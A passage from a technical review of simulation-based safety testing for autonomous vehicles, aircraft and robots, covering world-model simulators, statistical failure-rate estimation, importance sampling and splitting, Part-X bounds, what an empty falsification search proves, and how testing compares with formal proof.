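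The simplest way to simulate other road users is to replay their recorded movements, but a recorded car doesn't react if the tested car slows down. With replayed traffic, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that wasn't the tested car's fault, compared with 9 when the other cars could brake. In nearly all of the 195, a recorded car hit the tested car from behind.

Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that replay hides such collisions, but the increase was not statistically significant. The idea is plausible, because if another car hits the tested car from behind and ends the run, the tested car can't go on to cause a crash of its own. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers. *RECAST* (2026) also reports that changing only how the simulator drew the other cars changed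 the same driving system's results.

### World models that generate the test

A generative world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the actions of the car or robot, without an explicit representation of the scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one for driving in which several driving systems ranked in the same order as in a reconstruction-based simulator. This comparison doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on real roads. Over a 20-second drive, a measure of how far the model's video departs from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. The model generates video in chunks, and the car and surrounding traffic cannot change their paths until the next chunk begins, which introduces a timing error.

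Researchers have compared simulations of robots directly with reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show, and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of the robot's control policy accurately. For the best version, it also predicted which changes to the scene would reduce its success rate the most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But the predicted success rates were too low. The model was also worse at distinguishing the policies on unfamiliar objects, where all of them did badly.

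Other models err in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026), which compared world models with a conventional simulator, describes a likely reason. World models often show the robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. The correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't reveal this kind of bias. If three policies really succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 10, 25 and 40, the correlation is still 1.

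*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each. Its model predicted the outcome from each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to generated images. In falsification, they would have to react to them, and small errors in the images could then build up as they did for the steering networks.

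A falsifier also needs more than a good ranking, because it has to find the conditions under which a system starts to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on this, mainly against a conventional robot simulator. The best model's success rates correlated at 0.597 with the simulator's, compared with 0.942 when the simulator's runs were repeated. For the stage of the task at which policies fail, no model scored above 0.095, compared with 0.903 for the repeated runs.

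They also picked 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the world models predicted too small a change. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Noise in the simulator can't explain this, since fresh runs reproduced its changes almost exactly. A search in such a model would have little to guide it towards the bottle angle that makes the policy fail.

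World models can still be used to find possible failures to check on real robots. The Gemini Robotics team used its world model to place hazards in front of a simulated robot, and gave the robot instructions that it could carry out safely or unsafely. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour and reproduced examples on the real robot.

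## Estimating how often a system fails

Warner and colleagues tested a self-driving truck that never collided in 2,000 random runs but collided in 95 per cent of runs under adaptive stress testing. The 95 per cent measures how well the search had learned to pick sensor errors that cause a crash, not how often the truck would crash in use. A falsifier's counterexamples also don't show how often a system fails, because ten of them may all be variations on a situation that occurs once a century, and a single one may represent something that happens every day.

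### Counting failures in random runs

Statistical model checking estimates the failure rate from runs whose conditions a program draws independently from the scenario's probability distribution $p$. The estimate from $N$ runs is the share that fail:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\notin\psi\}$$

Hoeffding's inequality tells the tester how many runs to make. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

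$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This gives 18,445 runs for an error of at most one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 runs, the error is at most 4.3 points at the same confidence.

The formula works for any failure rate, which makes it more conservative than necessary when failures are rare. A Clopper–Pearson interval is usually much narrower because it uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures. For a 95 per cent interval after $k$ failures, the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have that chance. Five failures in 1,000 runs give an interval from 0.16 to 1.16 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper end of 4.8 per cent. The range of 25 to 90 per cent given earlier for the track tests is also a Clopper–Pearson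 interval.

If no run fails, only the upper end matters. A system with failure rate $P$ gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-P)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$P = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the truck's 2,000 runs without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is therefore 0.15 per cent, or one in 670. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of 2,000 runs without a collision. The bound holds only for independent random runs, so it does not apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose its inputs.

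To get the bound down to one in a million, the truck would need about three million runs without a failure. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours, so three million would take four and a half years at the same speed. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Even one failure in a million runs may be too many. If each run represents 30 seconds of driving, that rate is one failure every 8,300 hours of driving.

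Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. With $N$ runs and a failure rate of $P$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N P}$. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10 per cent therefore takes 100 million runs, and measuring it to within 1 per cent takes ten billion (*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*). In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) wanted 1,000 random failures of a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. They needed two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core.

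### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws the conditions from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. It then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\notin\psi\}, \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

In the earlier example, a failure takes ten gusts in a row, each with probability one in ten, so the failure rate is $10^{-10}$. If the proposal raises each gust's probability to nine in ten, about 35 per cent of runs fail. Each failure has a weight of $(0.1/0.9)^{10}$, or about $2.9\times10^{-10}$, and multiplying this by 35 per cent gives the original rate of $10^{-10}$. A hundred runs are enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 per cent.

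The tester in this example knew that gusts cause the failure, but the cross-entropy method can find a proposal without that knowledge. It starts from $p$ and, like the search version described earlier, repeatedly refits the distribution to the lowest-scoring runs of each batch. The main difference is that it weights each run by $p/q$. Without the weights, the proposal would move towards whatever causes failures, however unlikely. Once enough runs in a batch fail, the program refits the proposal to the failures alone, then draws fresh runs from it and computes the weighted estimate.

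### A precise estimate that is eight times too low

A proposal that misses some of the failures can produce a wrong estimate with a small margin of error. Suppose a van leaves the road on the right if the crosswind is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean, and on the left if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations below. If the wind follows a normal distribution, the van leaves on the right in 3.2 runs per 100,000 and on the left in 23.3, for a total of about 26.

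A falsifier has found only the failure on the right, so the tester centres the proposal distribution on it, at 4. Half of the runs now fail. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 per 100,000 with a 95 per cent margin of error of only 0.13, although the true rate is eight times as high.

The estimator is unbiased because the proposal can still produce a strong wind from the other side. The probability of this is about 3 in 100 trillion per run, and such a run would have a weight of more than three billion. Those weights would correct the estimate when averaged over endless repetitions, but 10,000 runs will almost certainly not include such a run.

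This also happened in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. A simulated pendulum could fall to either side, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the estimates were on average 54 per cent too low and varied little, so repeating the trial would not have exposed the mistake. Estimates from plain random runs varied far more, since 50,000 of them contain about one failure on average. The paper's method trains a network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state, so it can push the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning. Its average error was 4 per cent, which is less than the uncertainty in the reference value, calculated from ten million random runs with about 196 failures.

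One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution, $p$. If half of them come from $p$, no weight can exceed 2. In the crosswind example, the 5,000 ordinary runs have a 69 per cent chance of including a failure on the left, and a single one would add 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. Limiting the weights also allows us to compute an upper bound on the failure rate that accounts for failures the runs have missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) combines this way of mixing runs with a bound that holds for a finite number of runs. In tests on a cruise controller and a small drone, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from ordinary random runs.

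### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps, using thresholds $r_1 > r_2 > \dots > r_m = 0$ on the robustness $\rho$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\rho<r_1)\,P(\rho<r_2 \mid \rho<r_1)\cdots P(\rho<0 \mid \rho<r_{m-1})$$

The program might start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the lowest robustness, which sets a threshold between those runs and the rest. It copies the 100 runs and makes small random changes to their disturbances, accepting only changes that keep the run below the threshold. It also rejects some unlikely changes so that the runs still follow $p$. Then it lowers the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six thresholds, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. This takes at least 6,000 runs. The relative error would be about 23 per cent if the runs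 were independent, but it is larger because the copies resemble one another. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to reach a 23 per cent error.

Splitting depends on robustness to identify which runs are getting closer to failure. None of the braking car's reported runs was a near miss, so splitting might have few intermediate runs to build on in that case. Delecki and colleagues add that the method has trouble when there are very many disturbances. Neural bridge sampling (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) moves the runs more efficiently by following gradients, but it needs a simulator that can supply them.

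### Sampling all the ways to fail

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. An engineer who wants to see the others as well needs a sample from the failure distribution, in which each failure appears in proportion to its probability:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

Much of the recent work on estimating how often a system fails comes from Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) treated the task as Bayesian inference and used the simulator's gradients to move along a chain from one failure to the next. They ran several chains at once so that different chains could reach different kinds of failure.

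In 2024, Delecki and colleagues introduced the diffusion method that Warner and colleagues used on the truck. It works without gradients. Its network takes a desired robustness as input and generates disturbances meant to produce it, so the network can learn from near misses before it has seen any failure. The program retrains the network on every run so far that scored below a threshold, which it lowers from round to round.

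The table compares the method with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method. Coverage is the share of 1,000 true failures, taken from random runs, that have a generated failure nearby.

| System | Method | Coverage | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 88% | 67% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 3% | 91% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | – | 0% |
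| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Diffusion | 98% | 69% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 0.2% | 41% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Cross-entropy | 34% | 42% |

The lander result is more impressive than the F-16 result because lander failures are rarer. Each method could use 100,000 runs. That many random runs would probably not include any lander failures, but would include about 11 F-16 failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 80 per cent coverage on driving scenarios. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two large groups of failures.

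A varied sample helps engineers decide what to fix. The diffusion method produced nine truck collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues judged four of them unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and attributed the other five to the planner. But the sample doesn't show how often the truck fails, since the network learns to produce failures whether they are common or rare. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, scheduled by MIT Press for November 2026) treats falsification and failure-rate estimation together as ways of analysing failures by sampling.

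### Combining results from separate road pieces

Statistical model checking normally starts again for each new scenario, even if two routes share most of their roads. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) extends VerifAI to test each piece of road separately and combine the results. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides up the tested system instead.

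Suppose a car must not nearly stop more than once while driving along a straight road and then through an intersection. On the straight road, 80 per cent of runs have no near-stop and 15 per cent have one. At the intersection, 70 per cent have none and 20 per cent have one. The car meets the requirement with probability $0.80\times0.90 + 0.15\times0.70 = 0.825$.

This calculation assumes that the car enters the intersection the same way after the straight road as it does in the separate intersection runs. If it enters faster, the result will be wrong. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They weight each intersection run by how common its starting state is after the straight road, divided by how common it is among the intersection runs. They estimate both densities by placing a small bell curve on each recorded state and adding the curves. The method also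 assumes that the car's controller uses only the current state.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy on four pieces of road: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They made 1,000 runs on each piece and reused those runs to evaluate seven routes against four requirements. For comparison, they also made 1,000 runs on each complete route. The table shows four of the 28 results.

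| Route | Requirement | Complete route | Combined pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | Never slow for more than three steps | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | Never slow for more than three steps | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Straight, intersection, straight | Steers hard for three steps at some point | 0.628 | 0.548 |
| Straight, then the other three pieces in random order | Steers hard for three steps at some point | 0.310 | 0.426 |

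The two estimates were within 0.05 of each other in 20 of the 28 cases. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the largest gap, 0.116, to the joins between pieces. The car sometimes enters a piece in a state that is rare among that piece's starting states, so there are few suitable runs to weight, as in the crosswind example. They treat this case as an exception, but the estimates differ by 0.06 to 0.08 in several others. Two direct estimates from 1,000 runs each would rarely differ by more than about 0.045 by chance, so the joins may be causing smaller errors in those cases too.

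The routes with a random choice or order also seem to have used a different set-up. On a straight road followed by an intersection, the car met the requirement on slow driving in 67.5 per cent of runs. If the piece after the straight road is equally likely to be a curve, an intersection or a roundabout, the share can't exceed 89 per cent, even if the car never fails on the curve or the roundabout, yet the direct runs gave 98 per cent. It is therefore doubtful that one set of runs per piece was used for all seven routes.

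The method saves time through reuse. When each piece had its own 15 minutes of simulation, the combined estimates deviated from their 1,000-run values by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct runs with 15 minutes per route. When the pieces had to share 15 minutes, the average deviation was 0.038, compared with 0.039 for direct runs. Each method was compared with its own 1,000-run values, so these figures measure how quickly the estimates settle, not how accurate they are.

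### The assumptions behind a failure rate

A confidence interval covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. The estimate also depends on whether the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out.

Estimates of how often rare failures occur are especially sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If the standard deviation of the real crosswind is 10 per cent larger than the tester assumed, the van leaves the road 3.3 times as often as estimated. Running more simulations with the wrong distribution makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

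Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the truck's sensor noise. They argue that a sensor within the specification should make the truck at least as safe as in the simulations. At 50 metres, the assumed error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. But the model draws a new error at every step, so it leaves out lasting faults such as the bent mounting bracket described earlier. The 2,000 runs without a collision therefore provide almost no evidence about a sensor that always places the other vehicle 2 metres too far away.

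An incomplete simulator has a similar effect. Suppose one real drive in 10,000 involves a reflection that the simulator doesn't reproduce, and the car crashes on a tenth of those drives. The reflection alone then causes ten crashes per million real drives, even if the car has completed three million simulated drives without a failure.

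## What it shows when a search finds no counterexample

In the 2026 competition, several searches failed to find a violation that others found quickly. The requirement, AT1, was that a car not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds, under the fixed rule that lets throttle and brake change only every five seconds. Khandait and colleagues report that random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA each had ten trials of 1,500 simulations and found no violation. CRLFal found one in every trial, after about 31 simulations on average, and GLLMPro found one in every trial with its first simulation.

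The 15,000 random runs were independent, so the zero-failure bound from the previous section applies to them. With 95 per cent confidence, the inputs that violate AT1 occupy less than 0.02 per cent of the search space. This is true even though a driver can violate AT1 by holding the throttle down and not braking.

The bound applies to the share of the search space that violates the requirement, which can differ from the probability of a violation in use. Four throttle values and four brake values determine the speed in the first 20 seconds. If a violation required each value to lie in the most favourable 5 per cent of its range, random sampling would find one about once in 26 billion draws. Random sampling also picks brake values anywhere between 0 and 325, so nearly all the simulated drivers brake and accelerate at the same time. Real drivers rarely do that, but they sometimes floor the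 accelerator. To estimate the probability of a violation in real driving, the tester would have to draw the runs from a model of how people drive.

### What an empty search leaves open

When a search comes back empty, the system may be safe. There are at least five other explanations:

- The input format excludes the failure. Part-X, a search method described below, never violated the first-gear requirement AT51 with smooth input curves, but violated it in all ten trials with constant segments.
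- The optimiser is bad at finding this kind of failure. LLM-Falsifier never violated AT51 either, whereas FReaK did so in every trial, after 8.7 simulations on average.
- The budget was too small. Half of ForeSee's eight successful trials on AT1 took 381 simulations or more, so a budget of 380 would have left them empty.
- The formula is wrong, for example because a time window contains no samples and the requirement can never fail.
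- The simulator leaves out whatever causes the failure.

The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with the 82 aircraft encounters in which their search found no near-collision.

### Why guided runs don't count as random ones

The zero-failure bound can't be assumed to hold for a guided search. Guidance is meant to steer the search toward violations, but it doesn't always help, so 1,500 guided runs without a violation may be less reassuring than 1,500 random ones.

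Applying the bound to ForeSee's results on AT2, the limit on engine speed, can give a false conclusion. Random sampling violated AT2 in every trial, after 18.8 simulations on average, so violations fill roughly 5 per cent of the search space. ForeSee found no violation in three of its ten trials. An engineer who ran only one of those three, with all 1,500 simulations, and applied the bound would have concluded that violations fill less than 0.2 per cent of the space. If the runs had been independent and random, the chance of a trial with no violations would have been below $10^{-35}$.

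The bound multiplies together each run's chance of missing a counterexample, which is valid only if one run's result does not affect the choice of the next input. In simulated annealing, each proposal starts from the current input. If the search settles around a local minimum where the requirement holds, the next thousand runs may all test inputs near it and provide little more evidence than a few runs would. A surrogate model also makes runs dependent, because one misleading fit affects every input chosen from it.

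A tester can still get a valid bound by reserving some runs for independent random sampling and counting only those. If 500 of 1,500 runs are reserved, the bound is 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if all 1,500 were random.

A proof that a search method converges doesn't show that a finite search would find a counterexample if one exists. The annealing method of Abbas and colleagues is guaranteed to favour low-scoring inputs only in the long run, and they call the time this takes "invariably large". Lee and colleagues' tree search converges only as the number of iterations goes to infinity.

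A guarantee that holds only in the limit does not restrict what happens in the first 1,500 runs. A program that simulates the same safe drive a billion times before it starts sampling at random still has probability 1, in the limit, of finding any violation that fills a positive share of the space.

### Clearing the search space cell by cell

An empty search would prove something if the tester knew how fast the robustness can change. Scale each input to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the robustness $f$ of any two inputs $x$ and $y$ satisfies

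$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\max_i |x_i-y_i|$$

with a known $L$. Then a run at the centre of a cell of width $w$ also says something about the rest of the cell, because no point in it is further than $w/2$ from the centre along any axis. If the centre scores more than $Lw/2$, the whole cell satisfies the requirement.

Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into ten equal intervals gives $10^{10}$ cells. Running one simulation per cell, at one per second, would take 317 years. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

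AT1 can't pass this test because it is false, but the same requirement with a limit of 130 might. Going from no throttle to full throttle changes the car's top speed in the window by 120.2, so $L$ is at least about 120. Suppose $L$ is 120 and no drive is faster than full throttle without braking. A centre then has to score more than 6 to rule out a counterexample in its cell. Every drive scores at least 9.8, so the ten billion runs would prove the requirement for all inputs in this format. If the limit were 121, the lowest score would be 0.8. The worst cells would then need about 75 divisions along each axis, or $5.6\times10^{18}$ cells if they were all that small. A program can avoid many of these runs by using small cells only where the margin is small.

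Knowing which inputs matter also saves runs. In the version of AT1 with seven throttle and three brake control points, the last two throttle values come too late to affect the first 20 seconds. Leaving them out reduces the number of cells from ten billion to 100 million, which would take about three years to cover at one run per second.

Finding $L$ is harder. The steepest change seen in earlier runs gives only a lower bound on $L$, since the score may change faster somewhere between those runs. No finite $L$ exists for the gear requirements, because the score jumps when the car changes gear. A tester with only black-box access therefore cannot know that a cell contains no counterexample.

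### Part-X and the volume of the failures

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, asked what an engineer may conclude from an empty search, and proposed an algorithm that estimates how much of the search space violates the requirement. It replaces the known $L$ with a statistical model of the score:

1. Simulate a few inputs spread over the whole space and fit a Gaussian process to their scores. Choose some further inputs by expected improvement, as in Bayesian optimisation.
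2. Use the model to predict the score at many untried points, each with a margin of 1.96 standard deviations.
3. If even the pessimistic predictions are all above zero, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the optimistic ones are all below zero, classify it as violating.
4. Cut every undecided region in two, and repeat the process in each part with its own model.
5. Keep sampling the classified regions too, and reopen any whose new results no longer fit.

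Part-X stops searching when the budget runs out or when every region is either classified or too small to divide. It then adds up the volume where its models predict a violation. Because each region has its own model, a jump in the score makes only the nearby models inaccurate.

This worked well in low dimensions. On two standard test functions with two inputs each, the estimates came within 1 per cent of those from random sampling. Pedrielli and colleagues then tested the F-16's ground-collision avoidance from several starting altitudes, with three starting angles as the inputs. At each altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and used the same total number of simulations for random sampling. A negative lowest altitude in the table means the simulated aircraft went below ground level.

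| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a crash | Random batches with a crash | Lowest altitude Part-X found (feet) | Part-X upper bound (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.5 | 702 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 12 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 | 10 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 9 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.05 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | none given |

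At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no crash, although crashes exist. At 2,338.5 feet, neither random simulation nor Part-X found one, but Part-X's upper bound on the volume of inputs that lead to a crash stayed above zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call a result like this inconclusive and let the engineer decide whether the remaining volume is tolerable or the search should continue.

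### An upper bound of zero on a requirement that fails

Part-X also supplied bounds for the 2026 competition, but these are much less convincing. For the five cars in a line, CC4 requires that at every moment in the first 65 seconds, the gap between the last two cars be at least 8 throughout some five-second stretch that begins within the next 30 seconds. Part-X found no violation in ten trials and gave an upper bound of exactly zero. CRLFal found violations in eight of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average, and ForeSee also succeeded in eight.

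The next table shows Part-X's bounds alongside the results of random sampling under the same input rule. The estimated share is the number of violations random sampling found divided by the number of simulations it used.

| Requirement | Random trials with a violation | Estimated violating share | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | 0 of 10 | below 0.02% | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
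| AT52: stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 | 1.3% | 10 | 0 to 0 |
| CCx: all four gaps above 7.5 | 6 | 0.07% | 10 | 0 to 0 |
| AT1 | 0 | below 0.02% | 10 | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT6b: road-speed limit while the engine turns slowly | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| CC5: gaps with nested time windows | 10 | 2.7% | 10 | 20.9% to 59.0% |

On AT52 and CCx, Part-X put the upper bound on the share of violating inputs at zero, even though it found violations in every trial. On AT6b and CC5, its lower bound is many times the share estimated by random sampling. If both methods drew from the same space, the bounds are wrong in both directions. Khandait and colleagues published them without analysing them in depth.

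Part of the cause is probably how the interval is calculated. In the F-16 study, the upper bounds equal the average of the 50 estimates plus 1.96 times their standard deviation. If the competition entry used the same formula, ten estimates of zero would have a standard deviation of zero, so the upper bound would also be zero. The interval measures how closely repeated runs match, so it can be narrow even when the estimates are wrong.

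The single estimates may have been zero because Part-X had too few simulations for so many inputs. The five-car model has 40 input numbers under this rule, and cutting each of their ranges in half would create about a trillion regions. Part-X had 2,000 simulations per trial and used 20 to 40 on each new region, enough for 50 to 100 regions. Each Gaussian process therefore had to describe a huge region from a few dozen runs. Far from any run, a Gaussian process predicts a constant, its fitted average. If that average is well above zero, almost the whole region counts as satisfying the requirement, even if one of the runs violated it. If expected improvement has collected enough low scores to pull the average below zero, almost the whole region counts as violating the requirement. This would account for both kinds of error, but nobody has checked it on the competition runs.

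Part-X also gave a bound of zero for the F-16, which has only three inputs, so high dimension can't explain every zero bound. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list ten successes out of ten on the same requirement for both FReaK and LLM-Falsifier, each with a single simulation. The violations may occupy a very small part of the input space, or the set-ups may have differed.

Pedrielli and colleagues do prove limits on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. For one region with $n$ runs, the misclassified share $\varepsilon$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

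$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n}$$

where $p$ is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. Even in the best case, $p=1$, a region with 40 runs and $\alpha=0.05$ has a limit of 28 per cent. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 1,900 runs in that one region, nearly the whole budget of a competition trial. The proof also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian process are known in advance, and that the model built from the first few runs already predicts well. An engineer can check the second assumption on held-out runs, but in practice the settings are fitted to the same few runs.

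Part-X can still falsify well. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average, which is as good as CRLFal's result. Pedrielli and colleagues list higher dimensions as future work.

### When an empty search is still evidence

A search that finds no counterexample is some evidence that none exists if the same search would probably have found one that did. Testers can measure this by planting faults. They change the system so that it fails in a known way, run the search without directing it toward the failure, and record how often it finds the failure.

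Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the system has a fault of this kind, and $d$ the share of planted faults that the search finds. After an empty search the probability is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

If the probability of a fault before the search, $q$, is 50 per cent and the probability that the search would detect an existing fault, $d$, is 90 per cent, finding no counterexample lowers the probability of a fault to 9 per cent. If the search detects only 8 per cent of planted faults, and $d$ is set to that rate, the probability falls only to 48 per cent, so the search provides little evidence that the system has no fault.

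The F-16 experiments show why the planted faults need to vary in size. Lowering the starting altitude makes crashes easier to find. Part-X found a crash in every run at 2,300 feet, but in only 4 of 50 runs at 2,338.4 feet (the 8 per cent in the example). A tester who had tried only the lower altitude would have been far too confident that Part-X would find a crash if one existed.

When the requirement is a speed limit, the easiest way to plant a fault is to lower the limit until the car is known to break it. This tests whether the search can find high speeds, but not whether it can find a failure that needs four gear changes in a particular order. The planted faults therefore also have to resemble the ones the engineer is worried about.

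Using several tools helps if they search in different ways. ARIsTEO and ATheNA both missed AT1, but both are built on S-TaLiRo and its robustness score, so the second failure is weaker evidence than a failure by an unrelated tool would be. Tools that differ more can find counterexamples that the others miss. LLM-Falsifier was the best tool on AT1 but did very poorly on AT51, which FReaK falsified easily. Even so, several tools can all miss a counterexample that exists. In 2026, several tools found none for the steam condenser, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos had published counterexamples for it years earlier.

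The lowest robustness found is more informative than a simple pass. Starting at 2,338.5 feet, the F-16 cleared the ground by 0.06 feet, less than an inch, whereas from 2,400 feet it cleared the ground by 61.7 feet. In these experiments, each extra foot of starting altitude added about a foot to the lowest altitude reached. An engineer who had tested only at 2,400 feet could have subtracted the margin and correctly predicted that crashes would begin near 2,338 feet.

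A large margin is good evidence only when the score changes gradually and measures the right thing. On AT6a, the engine speed's large score masked the road speed's score, and the braking car had no near misses between stopping safely and crashing. Plotting the scores of all runs helps because a gap or a large flat area suggests that the lowest score is a poor guide to how the system behaves on inputs between those tested.

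Coverage measures show where the search has been. Dreossi and colleagues point out that the usual software measures, which count the program branches that tests have exercised, don't apply to the continuous states of the physical part. A low value on their own measure, which guides Rrt-Rex, is useful because it points to untested areas, but a high value is weak evidence of safety. A search can completely miss a region with 0.02 per cent of the volume and still have a coverage above 0.999, and the inputs that violate AT1 take up less than 0.02 per cent of their space.

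### What a test report should state

A reader can judge an empty search only with the details that the word "passed" leaves out. A report should give:

- the exact formula and sampling interval, with one trajectory that the monitoring program correctly rejects;
- the range and format of every input, and examples of realistic inputs that the format cannot represent;
- the search method and its settings, the number of trials, and all the simulations used, including those for tuning and for training a surrogate;
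- the number of independent random runs, the distribution they came from, and the bound that follows from those runs alone;
- the lowest robustness found, and the input that produced it;
- the planted faults, how large they were, and how often the search found them;
- the parts of the input and state space with few or no runs;
- the version of the simulator, and any comparison of its results with the real system.

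The result for the F-16 starting at 2,338.5 feet could be reported simply as "no violation found". A fuller report would include that neither 250,000 random simulations nor 50 Part-X runs of up to 5,000 simulations each found a crash, and that the closest pass was less than an inch above the ground. It would also include that when the aircraft started a tenth of a foot lower, only 4 of 50 Part-X runs found a crash.

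## How testing compares with formal proof, and how the two are combined

The searches on the F-16 did not settle whether the simulated aircraft can crash from a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet. A formal proof could settle this because it covers every combination of starting angles, but only for the simulated aircraft. The table shows what an engineer can conclude from a search and from an attempted proof.

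| Outcome | What follows about the model | What follows about the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample found | It breaks the requirement, provided the violation is larger than the numerical error | It may fail in the same way, but only a real test can confirm this |
| No counterexample found | Undecided, though independent random runs put a bound on the violating share of inputs | Undecided, and the simulator may also leave out the cause of a failure |
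| Proof found | Every behaviour within the proof's stated bounds meets the requirement | It meets the requirement as long as it behaves only in ways the model allows |
| Proof attempt failed | Undecided | Undecided |

A proof attempt can fail even when the system is safe. Many provers compute a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, but this region usually also contains states the system can't reach. Suppose an aircraft never descends below 3 feet, but the prover's region extends to 2 feet below the ground. The prover then can't show that the aircraft stays above the ground, even though the aircraft always does. A prover may also run out of time or memory.

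### Complete coverage of a simpler model

Engineers usually simplify the model for a proof. The proof still holds for the real system if the simplified model allows everything the real system can do. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, and the model's only assumption about braking is that full braking slows the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car then stops within $10^2/(2\times 6)$, or about 8.3 metres, on every road surface that meets the assumption. If the car slowed by only 2 metres per second every second on ice, it would need 25 metres to stop, and the proof would not apply.

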